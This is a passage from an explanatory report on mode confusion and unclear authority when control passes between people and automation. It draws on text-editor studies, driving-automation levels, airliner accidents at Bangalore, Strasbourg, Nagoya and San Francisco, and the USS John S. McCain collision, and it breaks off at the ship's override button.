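# Mode Confusion and Unclear Authority When Control Passes Between People and Machines

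## Modes, authority and transfers of control

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which mode a machine is in or what that mode requires of them. Pilots, ships' officers, drone operators, drivers and people who work beside robots all experience it, because they share a job with equipment that behaves differently at different times and sometimes does the job alone. It often causes only a few seconds of puzzlement, but it has also contributed to airliner accidents. Psychologists described the underlying error around 1980 in people typing at computers. Aviation researchers took up the subject as computers did more of the flying, and car makers faced the same problem when they began to sell cars that steer themselves for part of a journey.

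### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system in which its controls and automatic functions behave in a particular way. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) uses the universal remote control as an example. One handset controls the television, stereo, video recorder and cable box, with a row of buttons to select the device. A viewer starts a film on the recorder, the phone rings, and the viewer presses "mute". Nothing happens, because the handset is still in recorder mode, where television commands don't work. The handset has no display and its selector buttons look the same whichever one was pressed last, so the viewer has to remember which mode it is in.

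Pressing "mute" here is a mode error, an action that would be right in the mode the person believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. The term comes from Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), a study of roughly a thousand everyday unintended actions. Norman took the name from contemporary text editors, which had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. People who lost track of the mode typed text as commands or commands as text. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then destroyed the means of undoing the deletion.

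Norman's analysis of such cases still holds. The typist's intention, plan and keystrokes are sound, but the typist has already misread the situation, so typing more carefully would not help. In a less clear example, Norman reports that a person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it, but allows that simple habit could explain the error.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that treats the same input differently in different modes. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) measured how much the machine's design contributes. They had twelve experts and twelve novices insert words into documents in a version of the text editor vi, while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds.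 In some runs, pressing a key turned on insert mode, and the system kept it on until the person pressed another key. In others, the person had to hold down a foot pedal while inserting text. In half the runs, the whole screen also turned pink during insert mode.

The pedal and the pink screen both reduced mode errors, but the pedal reduced them more. On the more inclusive count of errors, the choice between pedal and key accounted for 15.6% of the variance and the pink screen for 4.8%. The pedal also helped people resume work faster after an interruption, while the pink screen did not. Experts in vi made more errors than novices on average, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a second experiment, a pedal that people had to keep pressed gave them more information about the mode than a pedal that latched. Sellen and her co-authors concluded that a mode the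 user actively maintains prevents errors better than one the system maintains. This was a small study of a typing task, but vehicle automation takes the less effective approach, since the system maintains the mode and often changes it too.

### When the machine changes mode

A text editor of this kind changes mode only when the user presses a key, so a user with a perfect memory would never mistake the mode. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, studied airline pilots whose flight computers could also make indirect mode changes, which follow from the system's own rules or are side effects of an input meant for something else. For instance, reaching a target altitude can end one mode and start another with no action from the crew. Remembering the last button press is then not enough. The pilot has to predict what the system will do next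 and, unlike a typist, can make an error by doing nothing.

Woods and Sarter found that pilots were most likely to be surprised when three conditions combined: the automation acted when they had not just instructed it to, they had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave them weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. A typical question was "What is it doing now?" Crews seldom noticed from their displays that the automation was not doing what they expected. They usually noticed when the aircraft did something wrong, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they had less time to recover.

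Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active, what it does, what it leaves the person to do and what will end it. A person can know any three of these without knowing the fourth. For example, a driver may read the mode indicator correctly and still not know that the mode will switch itself off at the next roundabout.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority is the power, at a given moment, to decide on an action and have the system carry it out. People easily confuse it with ability, which is having the skill, information and time to do the right thing, and with responsibility, which is the duty to see that things go well and to answer for it if they do not.

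Authority, ability and responsibility can each fall to a different person, as when three friends move house with a hired van. The friend at the wheel, reversing towards a wall, has authority over where the van goes. Another stands behind the van and is the only one who can see the gap, and so the only one able to judge it. The third, who signed the hire contract and will pay for any dent, is upstairs packing boxes. This works as long as the friend behind the van shouts and the driver hears. If the radio drowns out the shouting, the driver still has authority but can't use it well, and the friend upstairs may have to pay for damage they could not have prevented.

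A sensible arrangement gives nobody more authority than they are able to use well, and holds nobody responsible for what they lack the ability or authority to control. Partial automation makes this hard to maintain. A car's computer may do all the steering while the driver remains responsible for it, and the driver becomes less able to step in the longer they look away from the road.

### Transfers of control

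A transfer of control is any change in who or what holds authority. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, sort transfers by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. A driver who turns off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead, starts the transfer and ends up in control. A driver who turns it on starts a transfer to the car. A car that reaches the limit of its automation and tells the driver to steer starts a transfer to the driver. A car that brakes because the driver has not reacted to an obstacle starts a transfer to itself, if only for a second or two.

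Lu and colleagues observe that whoever starts a transfer and also receives control is usually ready for it. The risk is greater when one party starts the transfer and the other has to take over. For example, the automation may return the steering to a driver who is absorbed in a film, or a driver may turn on the automation in snow that it cannot handle.

Researchers debate how far a machine should go in taking control unasked. Lu and colleagues would allow it only when the person would otherwise be harmed, for example when a driver has a heart attack. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) try to justify machine-initiated exchanges of authority using probability theory.

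In this report, a handover is a transfer started by the party giving up control, and a takeover is a transfer started or completed by the party receiving it. When a car tells its driver to steer, it begins a handover, and the driver completes it with a takeover. In *When terminology hinders research*, Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found "takeover" used for the driver's part, for the whole transfer, and as a synonym for "handover". They proposed treating handover and takeover as parallel halves of every transfer, in which one party gives up control while the other takes it. If the driver never responds, the machine's remaining option is a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

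A person can also replace the automation's command with their own without a formal handover, for example by pressing the accelerator while cruise control is on. This is an override, and the automation may keep running during it.

Lu and colleagues classify only successful transfers. They leave out failed ones because it is hard to define formally which transfer someone intended. They also note that neither party may end up controlling steering or speed, but they do not count this as a driving state. These choices are reasonable for their purposes, but they exclude the cases where mode confusion does harm, in which one party thinks a transfer has happened when it has not.

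### The levels of driving automation

For cars, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) supplies the usual vocabulary. SAE is an engineering standards body, and its scheme has six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous; it may give warnings | All the driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving, and watching the road |
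| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watching the road, with full responsibility |
| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself within set conditions | Taking over when asked; the driver may otherwise look away |
| 4 | Drives itself within set conditions and copes with its own failures there | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

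*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take to reach Level 5* (Božović, 2026) cites the robotaxi company Waymo as the current example of Level 4. Mode confusion is most troublesome at lower levels, between Levels 2 and 3. The two can feel the same to the driver because the car steers and holds its speed in both. But the driver's duty is different, and one car may offer both levels in a single trip.

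Lu and colleagues modelled what the driver and the machine are actually doing, whereas the levels set out what each should be doing. Their model has a pair of switches for steering and another for speed. One switch in each pair lets the driver's command through to the vehicle, and the other lets the machine's through. If both are on, control is shared, and a weight on each command determines how much it counts. Alpha, a number from 0 to 1, measures how closely the driver is watching the road. In a Level 2 car with an attentive driver, only the machine's switches are on and alpha is 1. If the driver picks up a phone, alpha falls but the switches don't change. The car is still nominally Level 2, but the driver is treating it as Level 3.

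### Commands, displays and beliefs

Three things can conflict in such a system. The first is which input controls the actuators, the parts that move the wheels, throttle and brakes. The second is what the display shows, which may be wrong or nothing at all. The third is what each person believes about who is doing what, along with the assumption about this that designers built into the machine.

Andre and Degani describe an incident in which Degani was driving on a highway on a rainy night, in slow traffic, and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. During that time the accelerator pedal controlled the car's speed, but the cruise control was still on, ready to resume at 40, and nothing in the car indicated this. Degani then took an exit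 ramp that ran downhill and up again to a busy intersection, lifted off the accelerator, and expected to coast. Just below 40, the cruise control took over. Degani lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which happened to be empty.

Andre and Degani modelled the cruise control as a set of states and transitions. They found that the controls looked the same when the system was merely switched on as when a speed was set and the driver was overriding it. Even a driver who fully understood the design could not have predicted what would happen on lifting off the accelerator without remembering the last button press.

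Setting the actual controller against the person's belief gives four combinations:

| | Person believes they are in control | Person believes the machine is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in control | Belief and fact agree | Nobody is driving: the person holds back steering or braking that only they can supply |
| Machine is in control | The person acts as if alone: the machine may ignore their inputs, push against them or do something they did not expect | Belief and fact agree, though the person may still be wrong about what the mode leaves to them |

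Drivers have made both kinds of mistake about who is driving. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, cite work by Wilson and colleagues on drivers who thought the car was in its automated mode when they were responsible for driving it, and work by Banks and colleagues on drivers who did not understand that the car's autopilot was on. Wrongly believing that the machine is driving is the more dangerous mistake on a straight, empty road, because nothing happens until the first bend or slow car. Drivers who wrongly believe they are driving alone tend to find out sooner, when the wheel resists or the car speeds up, though Degani found that this mistake can also go unnoticed for ten miles.

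The table covers only the person's side, but the machine can also operate on a false assumption about the person. A Level 2 car is designed on the assumption that somebody is watching the road. If nobody is, a hazard can go unanswered even though both rows of the table show no problem. The result is an unowned decision, meaning one that must be made immediately but that every party is designed to leave to another, or believes it may. This happened in the fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in 2018.

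Over-reliance and distraction are related to mode confusion but distinct from it. A driver who knows that the car is at Level 2, knows that Level 2 means watching the road, and texts anyway is distracted. A driver who knows the rule but trusts the car to manage without them is over-relying on it. Neither has a false belief about the mode. A driver who thinks Level 2 permits texting does, and is confused about the mode even if they can name the level correctly. Kim and colleagues prefer a broader definition that also includes drivers who know the mode and its demands but do not act accordingly, such as those who keep their hands on the wheel at Level 3 out of habit. That definition suits a study of everything that goes wrong between driver and car. It is less useful to a designer, because a clearer mode display may correct a false belief but will do little for someone who already knows the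 rule.

In practice, one problem leads to another, as when a distracted driver misses the signal that the mode has changed. Over-reliance can also lead to a false belief about who is responsible. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which Level 2 automation performed so well that participants concluded they were no longer responsible for the driving.

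## How cockpit automation changes mode without the pilots noticing

Much of the evidence on mode confusion comes from airliners. A serious crash leads to a public inquiry, and the flight recorders preserve both what the automation did and what the crew said. Investigators can then compare what the automation was doing with what the pilots seem to have believed.

### The autopilot, the autothrottle and the mode annunciator

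An autopilot moves surfaces on the wings and tail to pitch the nose up or down and bank the aircraft. An autothrottle moves the thrust levers to set engine power. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how Boeing 737-300 crews instruct both systems. For an immediate change, a pilot turns a knob on the mode control panel to set a target speed, heading, altitude or rate of climb, then presses a button for the mode that will achieve it. For a whole route, a pilot types a sequence of targets into a keyboard unit, and the flight management computer works through them without further input. The aircraft offers at least five ways to change altitude.

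Height and speed are linked, which makes the vertical modes harder to follow than the sideways ones. At constant power, an aircraft speeds up when its nose drops and slows down when its nose rises. The automation can hold a speed by adjusting the power while the autopilot keeps to a flight path, or it can fix the power and hold the speed by raising or lowering the nose. In a descent with idle power and the nose controlling speed, the aircraft descends as steeply as it needs to hold that speed. If the pilot is holding the nose up by hand and the autothrottle has stopped adjusting the power, nothing is controlling speed.

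Pilots learn which modes are active from the mode annunciator, a row of abbreviations above the artificial horizon on each pilot's main display. It has a column each for thrust, pitch and roll, and also shows armed modes, which will engage when a condition is met. European authorities required such a display on the Airbus A320 and ruled that the position of the selector button did not count as one, according to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

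The abbreviations don't always match the names on the buttons. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, set out what a 737 pilot sees in the main vertical modes:

| What the automation is doing | Thrust column | Pitch column |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an altitude | MCP SPD | ALT HOLD |
| Following the computer's programmed descent (vertical navigation) | FMC SPD | VNAV PTH or VNAV SPD |
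| The same, stopped at an altitude set on the panel | FMC SPD | ALT HOLD |
| Climbing in level change mode | N1 | MCP SPD |
| Descending in level change mode | RETARD or ARM | MCP SPD |

"MCP SPD" on the display means a speed set on the panel. It appears in the thrust column when the autothrottle is holding that speed and in the pitch column when the aircraft's pitch is holding it. The display never shows "level change", although a button has that name. When vertical navigation levels the aircraft off at an intermediate altitude, the pitch column reads "ALT HOLD", and only the thrust column shows that vertical navigation is still engaged. A pilot who glances only at the pitch column will misread the mode, even though the display is working properly.

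### How an indirect mode change unfolds

Most indirect mode changes are routine, such as those that level the aircraft off at a target altitude. Just before leveling off, the aircraft briefly enters an altitude capture mode. Pilot inputs during the capture can cause trouble because the same input can have a different effect than it would in other modes.

This probably happened to the crew of an A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The A320 has a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle and the nose controls speed. A pilot normally engages it by dialling in a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. Sarter and Woods trace a less obvious route:

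1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had set earlier, and the system switched itself to altitude acquisition.
2. The pilot dialled in a lower altitude. In most other modes, this would only have stored a new target.
3. Because altitude acquisition was active, dialling the number was enough to engage open descent.
4. The annunciator changed to show the new mode, the engines went to idle, and the autopilot lowered the nose to hold the selected speed. In open descent the automation does not observe the altitude limits programmed for the approach.
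5. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Sarter and Woods infer the pilot's state of mind from these events. A pilot who did not know the aircraft was within 200 feet of the old target had no reason to expect a mode change, and so no reason to look for one on the annunciator.

Other indirect changes protect the aircraft. If a 737 pilot selects too steep a climb or descent in vertical speed mode and the airspeed drifts out of its permitted range, the system reverts to level change mode. The airspeed recovers, but the rate of climb or descent can change sharply without anyone touching the controls.

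### Strasbourg: one knob for two modes

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 from Lyon was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud when it flew into a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the pilots changed their plan late. They had prepared an approach to the opposite end of the runway, but accepted radar guidance to a different approach after learning that the first would mean a delay. This brought them in to the left of the approach line, and they had to manage the turn, flaps, wheels and descent all at once.

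The A320's control panel had one window and one knob for setting the descent, and a button switched both between vertical speed mode, in feet per minute, and flight path angle mode, in degrees. The window showed "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute and "-3.3" for a slope of 3.3 degrees. The captain had briefed a slope of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft descended at 3,300. It struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, about 45 seconds after starting its descent from 5,000 feet. At the intended rate it would have lost about 600 feet in that time.

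If this explanation is right, the crew believed they had commanded a gentle slope, while the autopilot was holding a steep vertical speed. The window showed "-33" with the mode named nearby in small characters, and the main display showed the true rate of descent. The automation had changed nothing by itself. The Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) concludes that the setting "almost certainly" stayed on heading and vertical speed from the last turn until impact. Those two modes were paired, as were ground track and flight path angle. The captain had been using heading mode to follow the controller's instructions, so the vertical speed setting may have come with it.

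The inquiry was less sure of this explanation than later accounts suggest. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) says that the investigators could not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so steeply. They thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode, because they had not changed it or had changed it incorrectly, or set the wrong value, apparently by entering the briefed number mechanically. They considered a fault in the panel "very improbable". The FAA's case study calls the mode error "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

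The Commission was surer that, whatever caused the steep descent, neither pilot noticed a descent rate four times too high, an abnormal nose-down attitude and a rising speed. Both were concentrating on lining up with the runway and had left the descent entirely to the automation. They had also skipped many of the required call-outs and the checks of height against distance. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which would have given them a last chance to avoid the crash.

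The captain had already been surprised once in an A320, in December 1991. The aircraft was descending towards a selected altitude in open descent when its rate of descent rose to 5,000 feet per minute, and the captain overrode the autopilot to level off. The airline and the manufacturer suggested only wind shear or the captain's use of the airbrakes, but never settled on an explanation.

### Nagoya: a go-around that nobody wanted

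Two years later, the pilots of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 fought their autopilot on the approach to Nagoya in Japan. The crash killed 264 people. In *Flight International*, Learmount reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying by hand in good weather, with the autothrottle engaged, when he accidentally activated go-around mode, which commands high power and a climb so that pilots can abandon a landing.

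The power came up, and the pilot pulled the thrust levers back, then engaged the autopilot. The autopilot was still in go-around mode, so it raised the nose. The crew pushed hard on the control column to get the nose down. On this aircraft, a hard push disconnected the autopilot in every mode except go-around. The pilots were moving the elevator, the hinged surface at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot was tilting the whole tailplane the other way, towards its limit.

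When the pilots finally disconnected the autopilot, the elevator could not overcome the tailplane, and they did not wind the tailplane back by hand. Automatic stall protection then added power, which pitched the nose up further, to 52 degrees. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground tail first just short of the runway.

The autopilot was flying a go-around and would give way only if the crew deliberately disconnected it. Their actions suggest that they still believed they were on an approach, with an autopilot that would give way to force or help them back onto the path. The annunciator displayed go-around mode throughout, and the pitching nose and rising power were consistent with it. But the display could not show that pushing on the column would no longer override the autopilot, so a pilot who had read the mode correctly could still have pushed.

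European certifiers made this exception deliberately. They regarded an automatic go-around as an emergency measure for landings in almost no visibility, with the pilots' hands off the controls, and did not want an accidental knock to cancel it. The FAA had allowed pilots to disconnect the autopilot by force on the aircraft it certified. The European authorities dropped their requirement in March 1996 as a direct result of the accident.

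The Nagoya crash also prompted the FAA to review modern flight decks, together with NASA, the European authorities and US universities. Learmount reports that the review team listed 24 accidents and serious incidents in which automation, or its effect on the pilots, was a factor. Airbus aircraft accounted for 13, Boeing for six and McDonnell Douglas for three. The team selected these cases, so the counts do not show which maker's aircraft were safer. The most common form of mode confusion on the Airbus aircraft was mistaking vertical speed for flight path angle or the reverse, which the Strasbourg inquiry also suspected.

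### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that had let go

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilot flying was landing a 777 at that airport for the first time.

The aircraft was too high, and the pilot wanted to descend faster, so the pilot selected flight level change, a mode that climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set for a possible go-around. The aircraft was already below it, so the selection commanded a climb, according to *Asiana 214*, an article in the aviation trade publication AIN. The pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle to stop the climb.

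At about 1,600 feet the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD. In a normal descent in flight level change, according to Informa Markets, the motors that drive the thrust levers disengage after the levers have rested at idle for two seconds. The levers then stay where they are until the pilot or the automation commands something else. Neither the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring nor the observer in the cockpit noted the change, according to the NTSB summary quoted in *777 THR mode logic*, a post on a pilots' forum.

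The crew had selected a landing speed of 137 knots, but the aircraft was at 103 knots three seconds before impact, according to AIN (2014). One of the crew had called for more power about seven seconds before impact, and a call to abandon the landing came with 1.5 seconds left.

Cox (2014), the NTSB's operations investigator on the accident, writes that all three pilots told investigators the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. Their belief was reasonable because the 777's autothrottle normally protects against low speed, but it does not do so in HOLD after flight level change. The annunciator displayed "HOLD", and the airspeed indicator showed the speed falling.

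Reading the annunciator might not have saved the crew. UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reported that the pilot flying told investigators the autothrottle was "always working", even after a change to HOLD. A pilot who believed this could have read the word, called it out correctly and still expected the autothrottle to maintain speed. FlightGlobal reported that other pilots of the 777 and the newer 787 had similarly misunderstood how the autothrottle and autopilot interact.

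The crew also unknowingly missed a chance to restore automatic speed control. Asiana's procedure for visual approaches was to switch off both pilots' flight directors, the guidance bars on the main displays, and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to controlling speed, but according to AIN, they never were.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew mismanaging the descent, unintentionally deactivating automatic speed control, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing late. The first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately and which "increased the likelihood of mode error" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Asiana Accident at San Francisco 6 July 2013*). Asiana accepted that its pilots had been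 at fault but called the warning "inadequate" and the autothrottle's logic inconsistent. Boeing blamed the pilots' actions and departures from procedure. KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem.

### What pilots knew when researchers asked them

Accident crews may be unusual, so researchers surveyed ordinary pilots. Wiener questioned Boeing 757 pilots in the late 1980s. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes and features they still did not understand. Sarter and Woods then asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe the surprises in detail, and received 135 replies to 887 questionnaires.

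Twenty-eight reports described uncommanded mode changes, most often the protective switch from vertical speed to level change. Thirty-eight concerned the computer's vertical navigation, and 25 of these came from pilots who could not picture the path the computer had calculated and so could not predict what it would do to follow that path. The reports show which parts of the system caused surprises, but the counts don't measure how often surprises happen, because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply.

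Sarter and Woods then tested twenty pilots, one at a time, in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had regular airline experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in such cockpits, and six were finishing their training for it. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, and an observer recorded what the pilot did. The researchers planted events in the flight to expose particular gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and asked further questions in quiet moments.

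Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks, such as changing the route, but more than 14 showed gaps in their knowledge on seven other tasks. The clearest example is the aborted takeoff. Below 64 knots, the 737's autothrottle is still driving the levers up to takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they will advance again. Disconnecting the autothrottle first prevents this. When asked how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did so only because that pilot thought it was standard procedure.

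Other probes bore directly on mode awareness:

- Five pilots named both of the main thrust annunciations that appear during takeoff, twelve named one, and three named neither.
- Five knew at what height go-around mode becomes available on the approach.
- Fourteen proposed at least one method of leaving the automatic approach mode that would not have worked. The scenario was a controller ordering an immediate turn to avoid other traffic.
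- When the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display from which the indications had vanished.

Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainees set a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would pursue it, nine times in all, while two of the fourteen experienced pilots did so, once each. Experience did not close the deeper gaps in knowledge, and some pilots had been unaware of them. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards.

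The study is limited because each pilot flew without a normal second crew member, and describing an aborted takeoff in a quiet cockpit differs from performing one. A pilot who cannot predict an annunciation may still recognise it when it appears but, as at Bangalore, a pilot who expects no change may not look.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) later measured more directly what pilots look at, recording the eye movements of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and height, far more than the annunciator. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected or to notice one the automation had changed. At other times they looked at an annunciation without working out what it meant for the aircraft. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) compared the eye movements of two-pilot crews with the call-outs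 that procedures require, and found that crews often departed from the prescribed routine of looking at a mode change and announcing it.

### Training and call-outs, or simpler modes

Airlines commonly respond by asking pilots to announce mode changes aloud. The case for this is strongest when one pilot makes a selection that the other does not see. At San Francisco the pilot flying did not call out "flight level change", and the monitoring pilot was probably busy with the flaps. The NTSB concluded that the monitoring pilot missed the mode for these reasons. A callout would have given the monitoring pilot a chance to object that the panel still showed 3,000 feet.

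A call-out works less well for an indirect change, because somebody must notice the change before announcing it. Woods and Sarter think that telling pilots to look harder or call out changes is generally ineffective, and that minor adjustments to the annunciator would help little. They would simplify the transitions between modes to fit what pilots expect, and build displays that show what the automation will do next. For vertical flight this probably means a side view of the planned path, like the moving map that already shows the route from above. The Strasbourg inquiry asked for the same thing. Pilots there had a detailed map of their horizontal position but no equivalent for height.

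The Strasbourg investigators were hard on the crew but did not think discipline would be enough. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) states that a crew's cross-checking could again become similarly weak, "whatever the level of training may be". The investigators also criticised the mode displays on all new aircraft for relying on small text that a pilot must look at directly and decode.

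In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe argue for better training. They gave 202 airline pilots short accounts of automation doing something unexpected, asked for explanations, and analysed the answers of 178. 83% of pilots gave only correct explanations when an aircraft had overshot its turn onto the approach line, which could happen for the same reasons to a pilot flying by hand. The figure was 49% when a pilot had dialled in a new altitude during altitude capture, much as at Bangalore, and the aircraft had kept climbing without levelling off. It was 21% when a flight computer had missed its programmed height restrictions.

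Flying hours, time on automated aircraft and source of training did not predict who did well. The captains in the sample averaged more than 9,000 hours on automated aircraft, so experience alone does not seem to teach pilots how the system works. Mauro and colleagues conclude that current training is inadequate. They would teach pilots what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is, and what happens when it reaches or misses that target. They doubt that designers can simplify the automation much, because it has to operate in a complicated environment.

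Their data support simpler design at least as well as they support more training. Understanding fell as the automation in the scenarios became more complex, and the study did not test whether the proposed training would reverse this. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that the systems needed more training hours than airlines had, and that pilots learned a few basic modes in class and the rest in service. Simplifying the systems is also difficult, because airlines use different modes and no single party can decide which to remove.

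Regulators and manufacturers responded to these accidents mostly by removing specific hazards. After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the window so that a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300", which is unlikely to be mistaken for 3.3 degrees. After Nagoya, the authorities dropped the rule that had kept pilots from disconnecting a go-around by force. These changes are narrow, but they help a tired or badly trained crew as much as a good one. Warnings are quicker to issue, and the French authority alerted A320 operators to the confusion between the two modes within a month of the Strasbourg crash, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). Such a warning is a sensible stopgap, but each new crew has to receive and remember it.

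After Asiana 214, the NTSB (2014) asked for better training, stricter call-outs and less complex automation. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should maintain the proper speed even in HOLD. But a hold mode can be useful. On a 737's takeoff roll, it lets a pilot above 64 knots pull the thrust levers back without the autothrottle motors pushing them forward again. Speed protection on the approach would have to distinguish a pilot who has deliberately set the power low from one who thinks the autothrottle is still managing it.

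## Control moved to the wrong station or left with the autopilot

The pilots at Strasbourg and San Francisco misjudged what the automation was doing, but their own controls still worked. On a ship's bridge or at a drone's ground station, the wheel and levers may move as usual but have no effect, because another station or the autopilot has control.

### Why a dead control looks like a breakdown

On a modern ship, the wheel sends orders to a control system, which accepts them from one station at a time. If control has moved elsewhere, turning the wheel has no effect, just as if the steering had failed. The person at the wheel seldom has reason to suspect a transfer, because somebody else made it or they made it themselves and forgot. Crews also drill for breakdowns, so they readily think of one. The US Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* covers "real and perceived" steering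 failures together.

Sometimes the steering really has failed. Insurance Journal describes a ship that hit a moored bulk carrier in the Houston Ship Channel in 2023. When the crew transferred steering from one side of the bridge to the centre, the rudder swung hard to port, contrary to the helmsman's actions. The chief officer pressed the transfer button several more times without success. After about a minute the master regained control of the rudder with the emergency override, but it was too late to avoid the other ship.

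If a crew's first action would fix either a fault or a misplaced transfer of control, the crew does not need to know which one it faces. The emergency procedures on USS *John S. McCain* and HMNZS *Manawanui* both began with such an action, but neither crew took it.

### USS John S. McCain: steering moved with the throttles

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait when it turned left across the tanker's path, although nothing was wrong with the destroyer's steering. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*.

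*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), a report by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, explains that the destroyer's crew could steer from five places. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side on the bridge. One sailor at the helm normally controlled both steering and speed, but the captain could assign the throttles to a second sailor at the lee helm. A separate station near the stern, aft steering, was for emergencies.

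In the computer-assisted steering modes, people at two stations had to act before control moved. In backup manual mode, any station could take control unilaterally, without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it. The Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), states that an "offer of control existed at all the other control stations". Unilateral transfer is useful when a station has to take over from one that cannot respond, but it also lets someone take control by accident.

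The captain of the USS John S McCain had ordered backup manual mode at 04:36. Written guidance said a computer-assisted mode was normal, but the captain told the NTSB that backup manual gave a more direct link between the console and the steering. Other captains had said they also preferred it in certain situations, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). Using backup manual removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control.

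At 05:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold course while adjusting the throttles, and ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles. During that change, someone moved the steering to the lee helm as well. Both sailors involved said they had been transferring only thrust, according to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's commentary on the official reports. The NTSB thought the steering had probably been transferred unilaterally from the lee helm.

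The helmsman reported a loss of steering at about 05:21. Three things then turned the ship into the tanker's path:

- The transfer had centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.
- The crew had unlinked the two throttles without realising it. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept turning at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, and pushed the bow further left.
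- Aft steering took control while its own rudder order was 33 degrees left, so the rudder swung hard left, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Singapore's investigators describe the 33 degrees as a steering test, whereas the NTSB calls the input inadvertent.

The ship's course changed from 228 degrees when the helmsman reported the loss of steering to 194 degrees two minutes later. The crew shifted steering between stations five times in about two minutes, according to The Diplomat (2017). They regained control of the rudder shortly before the ships collided, just before 05:24.

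### The override button

The console had an emergency-override-to-manual button. The NTSB found that pressing it would have restored steering control and probably avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted in PassageMaker. Pressing it was also the first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering.

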